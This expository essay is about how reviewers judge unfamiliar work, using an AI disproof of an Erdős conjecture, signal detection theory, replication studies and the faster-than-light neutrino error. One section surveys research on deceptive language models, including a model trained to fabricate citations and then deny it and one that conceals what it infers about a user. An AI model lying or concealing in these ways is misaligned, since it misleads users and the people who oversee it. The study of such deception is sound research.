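# How Reviewers Can Tell Deceptive or Hollow Solutions from Correct Unfamiliar Ones

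## The reviewer's decision and its two kinds of error

Review means deciding whether to accept a plan, proof, finding or program that someone else has produced. The *author* and the *reviewer* may each be a person or an AI system, and the reviewer often knows less about the subject than the author. The decision is hardest when the solution is *unfamiliar*, meaning that the reviewer has not met its method or conclusion before and would not have expected it. The reviewer may then accept a solution that only looks right (a *false acceptance*) or reject a correct one because it looks strange (a *false rejection*).

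A case from May 2026 had all of these features. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He found grids in which the count grows slightly faster than $n$, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ greater than zero.

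*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains why experts had reasons not to try the model's route. Erdős's grid uses one number system, and the natural generalisation is to pick a different one (a *number field*) and take more and more of its points. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians on the paper, calculates that any single field used this way gives exactly Erdős's bound, so the calculation gives no hint that changing the field would help. The model used an infinite sequence of fields of growing degree (roughly, growing complexity). Jacob Tsimerman had thought of letting the degree grow when he once looked for a counterexample, and considered it "a very scary dynamic".

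The manuscript also read well, and Arul Shankar found it "quite well written up". But people had used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to refine the exposition after the model produced the mathematics, so the polish was poor evidence of whether the proof was correct. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory but had little experience of the problem itself, to check the argument. W. T. Gowers had thought the conjecture unlikely to be false, and believed that most others had too. No one could settle the matter by drawing points and counting, because in the explicit version that the nine worked out, the exponent exceeds 1 by about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Litt therefore had to follow the reasoning, and he soon accepted it.

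That acceptance was right. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, cautions that the result leaves out all the times an AI system claimed a proof it did not have. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people than to be correct.

### Five kinds of work

*Correct familiar* work reaches a correct result by methods the reviewer already knows. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the easier problems on Erdős's list. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Problem 728 was solved with known methods, and Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

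Litt had to judge *correct unfamiliar* work. Another example comes from physics, where Mario Krenn's group used software to search for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, giving them a single shared quantum state. The resulting design looked nothing like the standard one from 1993. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn recalled in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. A separate mathematical analysis supported the design, and in December 2024 a team under Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

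*Honestly mistaken* work is wrong but offered in good faith. A language model may give an outdated answer about an event after its training cutoff. An AI agent may pass on a figure from a database it had no reason to suspect was corrupted. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of misleading behaviour in AI agents, explicitly does not count such reports as deception.

*Hollow* work meets the stated test or form but does not achieve its purpose, whether or not the author means to mislead. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, gave open problems to an AI agent and assessed its answers. Of the first 21 assessments reported, five found a complete solution, and two found a correct solution to an easier problem than the one posed. A referee could check every line of such a proof and find no error, even though it does not answer the original question.

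*Deceptive* work is wrong or harmful, and its author presents it to make the reviewer believe otherwise. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a language model to invent plausible academic citations when answering questions about AI safety. The model openly refers to this behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when a user asks.

A reviewer deciding on a single item does not need to distinguish honestly mistaken, hollow and deceptive work, because all three deserve rejection. The difference matters when judging how far to trust a warning sign. An honest author's errors do not depend on what the reviewer checks, but a deceptive author can put the error where the reviewer will not look and add whatever marks of quality the reviewer rewards. A check that exposes most honest mistakes may therefore do very little against deception, and the only way to find out is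 to try it on examples of both.

### Why deception is hard to label

Such examples are scarce because deception requires intent, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether it was intended to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term strategic deception for a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about an outcome. They contrast this with simpler cases in animals. A stick insect's body shape misleads predators, but the insect can't control this. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player, however, bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, and would play differently against an opponent who thought differently. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, an experimenter would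 have to vary what the target believes and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which can't be done with a single transcript.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the difficulty with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the system trades and conceals the trade. Any transcript of those runs looks like deceit, yet nothing in the mechanism selects concealment because it brings an advantage. To rule out this kind of chance, an investigator must show that the system favoured the false report over the true one, and that it did so more strongly when falsehood brought an advantage. A reviewer can usually leave open whether the strategy arose within the model or came from its training or instructions, since a forged result is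 no better for having been forged on request. The answer may also be mixed, since *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) points out that habits left over from training and the pursuit of a goal can jointly produce the same false statement.

This makes it hard to measure how well a detector or a human reviewer catches deception, because the measurement needs *ground truth*, a fact about each case established independently of the review being tested. Smith and colleagues examined several test sets and found the labels doubtful. In an example from one called MASK, the prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, as the scenario invites, but it wrote the answer like a short story, describing its own steady voice. MASK scores the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect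 that the model was writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Another test uses a prompt stating that a correct answer about viruses will help the user make a bioweapon, and counts a wrong answer as deception. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, frequently gave the wrong answer and then said it had done so on purpose. That looks more like a clumsy refusal than deception, though Smith and colleagues allow that the model might be trying to deceive and failing to suppress the confession. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When its instructions stated that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini maintained that identity so firmly under questioning that Smith and colleagues interpreted the result as an altered belief, which would make the false statement sincere.

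Later work has narrowed what it tries to detect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) drops intent and looks only for statements that the model believes to be false, though it concedes that belief is hard to establish. *AgentDecept* also drops belief about the motive and tests whether the agent's account to the user is materially misleading, judged against the record of what the agent did. This criterion gives usable labels, but it groups deliberate deception with deception that involves no intent.

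Cooney and colleagues tried to keep belief as a requirement for lying and to verify it. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal things, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One of them reasons that the user is female, chooses feminine word endings when translating the user's sentence into French, and denies any knowledge of the user's gender when asked. A second AI model that read the reasoning told lies from honest answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Three detectors that did not read it scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The 0.82 overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. They acknowledge that proving a model holds a contrary belief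 already requires detecting the lie, so the collection can contain only lies that some method catches.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents trying to influence one another, proposes estimating bounds on deliberate deception and hallucination instead of labelling false claims as one or the other. False claims that an agent later acknowledges give a minimum for deliberate deception, and those it does not acknowledge give a maximum for hallucination. The minimum is unreliable because an agent may recognise a falsehood only when someone asks about it. Shkolnikov's argument against inferring earlier states from later reports applies directly here. Even identifying false claims was difficult, and an audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of the flags for them were wrong.

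Detection rates for AI deception therefore come mostly from cases that an experimenter staged or a model admitted to. Detection rates for *wrong* work are more reliable, because an experimenter can plant an error and know that it is there.

### Stricter thresholds and better discrimination

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance: the share of correct work they accept and the share of wrong work they accept. A reviewer who accepts 80% of correct work and 40% of wrong work has a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 40%.

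Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and instruments pick signals out of noise, separates two ways of changing those numbers. It supposes that every piece of work leaves the reviewer with some impression of soundness. Correct work leaves a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer accepts whatever falls above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures discrimination:

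$$d' = z(\text{acceptance rate for correct work}) - z(\text{acceptance rate for wrong work})$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25. The reviewer above has a $d'$ of 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1.

Suppose this reviewer raises the threshold until only 5% of wrong work gets through. The curves have not moved, so $d'$ is still 1.1, and the acceptance rate for correct work falls from 80% to about 29%. The reviewer now accepts less wrong work but rejects more correct work. Accepting only 5% of wrong work and still accepting 80% of correct work would require a $d'$ of about 2.5. The reviewer cannot raise $d'$ by adjusting the threshold, only by getting new information or becoming more skilled at using it.

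An overall accuracy score does not separate a change of threshold from a change in discrimination. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. A customer review exposing the error was always on screen. The experimenters varied whether each customer review was labelled with the restaurant it described, and how the recommender described checking its work, from no account to a detailed one asserting that it had verified the criterion in question. Without the labels, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most detailed one. The fall came from a stricter threshold. False rejections rose from 39% to 60%, while the models caught at least 99% of errors throughout and $d'$ rose from 2.4 to 2.7. Three of the five models produced most of the rise in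 false rejections.

The models missed so few errors that the estimate of $d'$ depends on a handful of judgments, and the experiment does not cover errors that the reviewer cannot see. Labelling each customer review with its restaurant gave the models useful information, and false rejections fell in all five while they still caught nearly every error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the corresponding point that, when people take advice from AI, equal accuracy under two designs can hide a shift in how much evidence they require before deciding.

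Small tests can also make a reviewer look better than the evidence warrants. If a reviewer rejects ten wrong items out of ten, the observed false acceptance rate is zero and $z$ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formula to people checking AI-assisted work, uses a standard correction that adds one half to the number of false acceptances and one to the total. The estimate becomes 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%. This can still be too low, because a reviewer who accepts a fifth of all wrong work would reject ten out of ten about one time in nine.

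### What an acceptance is worth

A reviewer's two rates do not settle how far to trust the work that the reviewer accepts. That also depends on the *prior*, the probability that the work is correct, judged before a given signal is seen. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the signal} = \text{odds before the signal} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

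A signal's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often it appears with correct work than with wrong work. A reviewer's acceptance is a signal, and its likelihood ratio is the acceptance rate for correct work divided by the rate for wrong work.

If 20 of 100 unfamiliar plans are correct, the prior odds that a plan is correct are 1 to 4. If a reviewer accepts 80% of the correct plans and 40% of the wrong ones, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2 (80% divided by 40%), and the odds that an accepted plan is correct are 1 to 2. The reviewer accepts 16 correct plans and 32 wrong ones, so only a third of the accepted plans are correct. If the reviewer accepted only 5% of the wrong plans and still accepted 80% of the correct ones, the likelihood ratio would be 16 and the odds would be 4 to 1.

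| Reviewer | Correct plans accepted, of 20 | Wrong plans accepted, of 80 | Share of accepted plans that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of correct and 40% of wrong plans | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| Same discrimination, stricter threshold (29% and 5%) | about 6 | 4 | about 60% |
| Better discrimination (80% and 5%) | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Strictness alone improves the set of accepted plans, but it also rejects 14 of the 20 good ones. Those losses are easy to overlook because people seldom find out whether a plan would have worked if nobody adopts it.

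The reviewer who did so badly here would look competent on ordinary work. If 80 of the 100 plans were correct, accepting 80% of the correct plans and 40% of the wrong ones would let through 64 correct plans and 8 wrong ones, so 89% of the accepted plans would be correct. A good record on familiar submissions is therefore weak evidence that the unfamiliar ones a reviewer accepts will be correct, even if the reviewer judges both kinds equally well.

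Review can be necessary even when the prior is high. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct, and argues that it would still be unusable because a reader would have to check all 100 to find the bad one. The argument is strongest where later results build on earlier ones and a single false lemma can spread. It is weaker where checking takes far less work than discovery, as it did for Litt, or where an occasional failure is tolerable. How much error to tolerate depends on how serious each mistake would be, which should also help determine where to set the threshold.

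Strangeness should lower the reviewer's prior that a proposal is correct. Surprising scientific findings have replicated less often than unsurprising ones, and when every expert would have passed over a proposal, they would usually have been right. Gowers's low probability for a counterexample was reasonable given what mathematicians knew. But once the reviewer has lowered the odds to 1 to 4 because a plan is strange, its strangeness provides no further evidence, since the 20 correct plans in the pile are as strange as the 80 wrong ones. Good prose does not help either if the author writes equally well about correct and wrong plans, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 and the odds do not change. The reviewer needs signals that separate right from wrong among strange proposals. The photon design's strangeness convinced Krenn that it must be wrong, but a faulty design could just as easily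 have produced the same reaction. The separate calculation was better evidence, because most faulty designs would have failed it.

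## What surprise says about whether a claim is true

How much a reviewer should doubt a strange claim before examining it depends on how often such claims have been wrong. One of the few counts comes from psychology. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals, all published in 2008. Their results matched the originals 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Researchers on the project also rated how surprising each original finding was.

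Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, used logistic regression to estimate how four features changed the odds that a finding would replicate: citations to the paper, citations to its first author, the prestige of that author's institution, and the surprise ratings. Only surprise had a fairly strong relation to replication, with a coefficient of −0.663 (95% credible interval −1.225 to −0.121). The coefficient is a change in log odds, so each extra unit of surprise multiplied the odds of replication by $e^{-0.663}$, or about 0.52. A reviewer can read this as a likelihood ratio of roughly one half, though the interval allows anything from 0.29, which would be a serious warning, to 0.89, which would hardly matter.

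The same data also gave a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the observations. It favoured the hypothesis that surprise has no relation to replication by 1.58 to 1, but Dougherty and Horne treat anything short of 3 to 1 as uninformative. This is compatible with an interval that excludes zero, because the Bayes factor penalises the rival hypothesis for including many strengths of relation that fit the data badly. Surprise probably does count against a psychology finding, but 100 replications are too few to determine how much.

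Part of the relation may also come from the way journals choose papers. In the same data, more surprising findings were slightly more likely to appear in journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal). Dougherty and Horne found slightly weaker statistical evidence in such journals across a much larger set of papers, and they suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a finding is novel. If that is right, some surprising findings failed because their evidence was weak. In that case, a reviewer who has already marked a paper down for weak evidence should not also mark it down by the full amount for being surprising.

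Ordinary claims often fail too. The SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested a broader sample. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Each replication used data the original researchers had not used, and succeeded if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% of the papers when each paper counted once. For about 10% of the papers, the replications gave a significant result in an opposing pattern.

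The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from $r = 0.25$ in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so that share typically fell from about 6% to about 1%. Small samples explain few of the failures, since the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The definition of success matters more. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, the highest from a method that pools the new data with the old. They also could test only what was feasible, and a replication can fail because of a difference between the two studies that nobody thought important.

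With those reservations, a published positive claim in these fields starts with roughly even odds of replicating. If the estimate from psychology carried over, a claim one unit more surprising than average would start with about a one-in-three chance.

### Forecasts of which claims will replicate

People predicting whether a claim will replicate can use everything they know about it, including how surprising they find it. SCORE collected predictions for 3,000 papers in two ways. In one, participants traded assets whose value depended on replication outcomes, and the organisers read the market price as a probability. In the other, small groups discussed each claim under a set procedure, and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked both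 methods against 37 independent replications and found a median AUC of 0.76 for each.

AUC stands for the area under a curve. To draw the curve, one moves the threshold for acceptance from the strictest setting to the laxest and plots, at each setting, the share of good claims accepted against the share of bad ones accepted. The area underneath equals the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Because the measure covers every threshold, it reflects discrimination alone. If the forecasts follow the two overlapping bell curves of signal detection theory,

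$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. An AUC of 0.76 then corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.0, slightly worse than the reviewer who accepted 80% of correct plans and 40% of wrong ones. With only 37 replications the estimate is also loose. If about half of them succeeded, its standard error is around 0.08.

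Forecasters tend to be too hopeful. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. The markets implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, while average survey answers correlated at 0.26, with an interval that included zero. Experience may not help much. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), beginners and more experienced participants used a structured procedure to judge research produced quickly during a crisis. Both groups did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference in accuracy.

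Early machine forecasts came from SCORE's three AI systems, which learned to predict what human experts would say about a claim. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that the systems matched the spread of human judgments modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of SCORE, then ran a public contest, described in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and $p$-value. They could use any automated method, including large language models.

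The organisers scored the entries by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives figures for all three rounds, counting each team's best model.

| Round | Claims tested | Teams that beat a constant 50% forecast | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
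|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, after the organisers released the first round's outcomes as training data. The third round used health research instead of SCORE's claims, and the models became overconfident, with their highest forecasts well above the actual success rate.

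These results can be converted into likelihood ratios. In the second round, 55% of all claims replicated, compared with about 78% of those in the top-rated fifth, so a top rating multiplied the odds by about 2.9. In the third round, it multiplied them by about 1.8. A reviewer could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which claims to test first, but they are too weak to make a claim likely if it starts at odds of 1 to 99.

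### Why a just-significant result does little for an unlikely claim

The original statistics already show much of the difference between claims that replicate and claims that fail. A $p$-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result statistically significant when $p$ is below 0.05. Readers often take this to mean a 95% chance that the effect is real, which ignores how likely the effect was before the study.

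A result that lands exactly on $p = 0.05$ lies 1.96 standard errors from zero. The hypothesis that fits it best is one that predicted exactly the effect observed, and even that hypothesis makes the result only

$$e^{1.96^2/2} \approx 6.8$$

times as likely as no effect would. For a claim that began at even odds, a likelihood ratio of 6.8 gives a probability of 87%. For one that began at 1 to 99 it gives about 6%. Most real hypotheses are vaguer than the ideal one, so they gain less.

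Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If ten teams independently test a false idea, the chance that at least one of them gets a significant result is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. A true effect would almost certainly produce at least one success in ten adequate studies, so if a reader hears only that somebody found the effect, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) calculates how likely a claim is to be true after several successes. If at least three of ten studies are significant, and each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a claim with prior odds of 1 to 10 has a 90% probability of being true. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, roughly the odds that a randomly chosen gene is a cause of a disease, the probability is still under 1%. The calculation assumes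 that all ten results are known and that none is biased.

In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated how often a result at $p = 0.05$ would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the study with the same sample size. They used published test statistics to estimate the typical size of true effects in each field, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. The estimated chance is 0.25 in experimental economics, 0.22 in psychology, and 0.10 for social science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*. Even at $p = 0.01$, it is only 0.40 in economics, and a chance of 0.80 requires $p$ below 0.00006.

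Statisticians call the cause the winner's curse. A small true effect usually crosses the threshold only when chance has exaggerated it, and the next sample seldom exaggerates it as much. Vu and Faridani's simple model predicted about as well as prediction markets did. On the 70 studies with both forecasts, the model had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets had 0.220, though neither is far below the 0.25 of a constant guess. The markets did better for social science and worse for economics.

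Vu and Faridani call an effect near zero if a study of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it in the right direction. For a result at $p = 0.05$, they put the probability of such an effect at 0.16 in economics and 0.76 in the *Science* and *Nature* experiments. These probabilities differ at the same $p$-value because the two sets of studies began with different mixtures of large and negligible effects. None of this means that three quarters of just-significant findings in economics are false.

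Their figures for economics show that a successful replication cuts the probability of a near-zero effect from 0.16 to 0.02, while a failed one raises it only to 0.21. A failed replication is weak evidence against an effect because a study of that size would often miss a real one. A reviewer who wants a test that could refute a surprising claim therefore needs a larger sample than the original.

### Whether extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence before publication

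The arithmetic supports the saying, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but it doesn't settle when the evidence has to arrive. *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021) presents a debate about this as a conversation among nine researchers. It starts from a report that honeybees can do arithmetic. Experimenters had trained bees to look at a pattern and then choose another with one more or one fewer element, depending on the first pattern's colour. The bees then applied the rule to a starting number that had not appeared in training.

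Richard Shiffrin, a cognitive scientist, found the claim unlikely but would publish it anyway. He thinks a claim gains general acceptance after a long series of tests, and that a strict standard at the start would fill the literature with what people already believe. He accepts many false leads for a few important discoveries, and thinks the harm is small because other scientists ignore most papers. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a statistician and psychologist, replies that journals generally demand strong claims and that a published claim is almost impossible to dislodge. His example is the discredited study linking vaccination to autism, which kept doing damage after its retraction. He also points to social psychology's flagship journal, where 30 of the 31 original studies in the 2015 project had statistically significant results, but only 6 of the 31 replications did.

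Joachim Vandekerckhove challenges the idea that scientists ignore bad papers, because a paper with no published follow-up may have prompted several costly failures that nobody wrote up. However strange the claim is, he wants researchers to register their studies publicly before collecting data, so that readers can see whether a striking result is typical of the procedure or the best of many attempts.

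People also disagree about what is extraordinary. Marco Zorzi was not surprised by the bees, because he knew of theoretical work in which basic number skills emerged in almost randomly wired neural networks. If reviewers had to require more evidence for surprising claims, the amount the bee paper needed would have depended on who reviewed it. Mary Murphy adds that reviewers are already more suspicious of women and members of under-represented groups, so an extra requirement that relies on judgment could increase that bias.

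More data would not always show whether a surprising claim is true. Jonathon Crystal once reported that rats have metacognition, meaning that they can judge what they know. Other researchers then built a simple model without metacognition that reproduced the key patterns in the data. Crystal simulated the model, saw the same result and changed his mind. His observations may well have been repeatable, but he had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Testing a rival explanation is a much better way to catch that kind of error than replicating the experiment.

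Much of the disagreement arises because a single decision to accept a paper covers both its results and its broad claims. Richard Morey proposes that researchers publish the methods and basic results of every experiment, and make broad claims only in later papers that draw many results together. Reviewers could then apply Shiffrin's lenient standard at the first stage and Wagenmakers's strict one at the second. Without that separation, the right standard depends on what acceptance leads to. Shiffrin's argument assumes that later tests will catch the mistakes, and he makes an exception for reports with immediate consequences for society. A reviewer who approves a plan for immediate use can't rely on later tests, so the stricter standard is better in that case, even though it means rejecting some discoveries.

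### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. This was a very unlikely result, because it would contradict special relativity. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) timed a beam of neutrinos, which pass through rock almost unhindered, over about 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva. Light would take about 2.4 million nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to cover that distance, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner.

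The report had nearly every mark of careful work. It used 16,111 neutrino events from three years. The team analyzed the data blind, deliberately using outdated timing values that gave a meaningless answer of about 1,048 nanoseconds, and put in the correct values only after completing every calibration. Swiss and German metrology institutes had checked the link between the clocks at the two sites. A table gave the sizes of twelve possible sources of error, which together came to 7.4 nanoseconds. The result was six standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce about twice in a billion tries. The paper offered no theory and stated, "We cannot explain the observed effect in terms of presently known systematic uncertainties."

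The OPERA paper also disclosed evidence against its result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, and the excess over light speed that OPERA measured was more than ten thousand times larger. At OPERA's speed, the supernova's neutrinos would have reached Earth about four years before its light. The supernova's neutrinos carried far less energy than OPERA's, so both measurements could be right if speed depended on energy. Adam and colleagues compared OPERA's lower-energy and higher-energy neutrinos and found no sign of a difference in speed, though the uncertainty was too large to exclude one. *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino* (2011), a response by theorists, fitted energy-dependent speeds to OPERA's data and to other experimental limits, and called for further experimental checks.

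The figure of two in a billion is easy to misread because it is the probability of so large a discrepancy if the listed errors are the only ones. The relevant probability is the chance that an experiment this complicated contains a fault nobody has noticed. If one in a thousand such experiments had an unnoticed fault that could produce this result, the likelihood ratio in favour of faster-than-light neutrinos could not exceed about 1,000, however many neutrinos the team recorded. That would not be nearly enough to overturn a principle as well tested as relativity.

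There was such a fault in the optical fibre link that carried the time signal 8.3 kilometres from the surface to the underground detector. The original table gave the fibre's delay an uncertainty of one nanosecond because two methods of measuring it had agreed. Adam and colleagues reported in a later version of the paper that the fibre had not been properly connected to the detector's master clock. The team reconnected it in December 2011, and recalibration changed the delay by about 73 nanoseconds. They also found that the master clock's oscillator ran slightly fast.

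To learn when the problem began, the physicists used records of muons, particles produced by cosmic rays and unrelated to the beam. A few muons travel almost horizontally through the mountain, crossing OPERA and then a second detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' time stamps should stay constant, but it had jumped in August 2008, stayed at the new level and dropped back in December 2011. The fault had therefore been present throughout the three years of neutrino data. This explains why the early arrival had looked stable when the team compared years, seasons, and day with night, since every event had been timed through the same bad connection.

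In March 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (2012) reported a test of the claim with another detector in the same laboratory. CERN had sent the protons that produce the neutrinos in pulses about 3 nanoseconds wide, compared with 10,500 for OPERA's original pulses, so the ICARUS team could time each neutrino individually. They recorded only seven, whose average arrival time differed from that expected at the speed of light by 0.3 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 4.9 from statistics and 9.0 from the equipment. Seven neutrinos were enough to contradict OPERA's 16,111 because the ICARUS team did not use OPERA's timing system. In May 2012 OPERA repeated its own measurement with repaired timing and a similar beam, and *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam using the 2012 dedicated data* (2012) gives a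 difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, well within the error.

OPERA's candour was poor evidence that its result was correct, since an honest team with a loose fibre would have written the same paper. But it did make the result easier to test. The paper gave a separate delay for each part of the timing chain, so physicists could measure each delay again and find the one that was wrong.

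## How reviewers misjudge new work

Physicists were right to doubt OPERA's neutrinos, but reviewers can also doubt correct work. It is hard to count how often they do, because people rarely try out what they have rejected. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) therefore measured the narrower question of whether expert evaluators give novel proposals lower scores than similar but less novel ones.

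Boudreau and colleagues ran the experiment inside a real competition for research grants on endocrine (hormone-related) disease at a US medical school. 142 accomplished researchers evaluated 150 short proposals. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords. The team then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles at the time.

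They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), which is about one standard deviation of the scores. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The 2.67-point estimate is for proposals with similar topics, lengths and references, from applicants with similar publication records. Without these controls, the gap is only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no penalty. Adding controls generally made the penalty larger, so Boudreau and colleagues argue that hidden differences between proposals are unlikely to explain it. But they had the necessary data for only 689 scores. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, those scores cover roughly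 50 proposals, which is not many for separating the effect of novelty from those of topic and applicant.

Even if the penalty for novelty is real, it might be deserved. Nobody knew which proposals would succeed, and Boudreau and colleagues concede that novel ones may be worse on average. *The Novelty Paradox and Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the work, attributed only a minority of the penalty to doubts about feasibility. That leaves open whether the evaluators misunderstood the novel proposals or correctly saw less promise in them.

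The experiment gives firmer evidence about expertise because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about 1.1 points lower than those whose research was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more problems. They found no sign that specialists were harsher on novel proposals than on familiar ones, so a specialist's low score for a novel idea may reflect how strictly they score everything in their field.

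### Papers that journals turned away

Rejected papers are easier to track than rejected proposals, since they often appear elsewhere. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the accepted papers gathered more citations on average, but that the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

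The 14 rejections are weak evidence of a bias against outstanding work. The journals accepted about one in 13 of the manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere. If they had picked the same number at random, they would still have rejected all 14 about one time in three. Siler, Lee and Bero also did not measure whether the papers were unusual. A high citation count does not mean that a journal was wrong to reject a paper. Fiona Godlee, then editor-in-chief of the *BMJ*, pointed out that a clinical journal may turn down an excellent biotechnology paper because it is of little use to clinicians.

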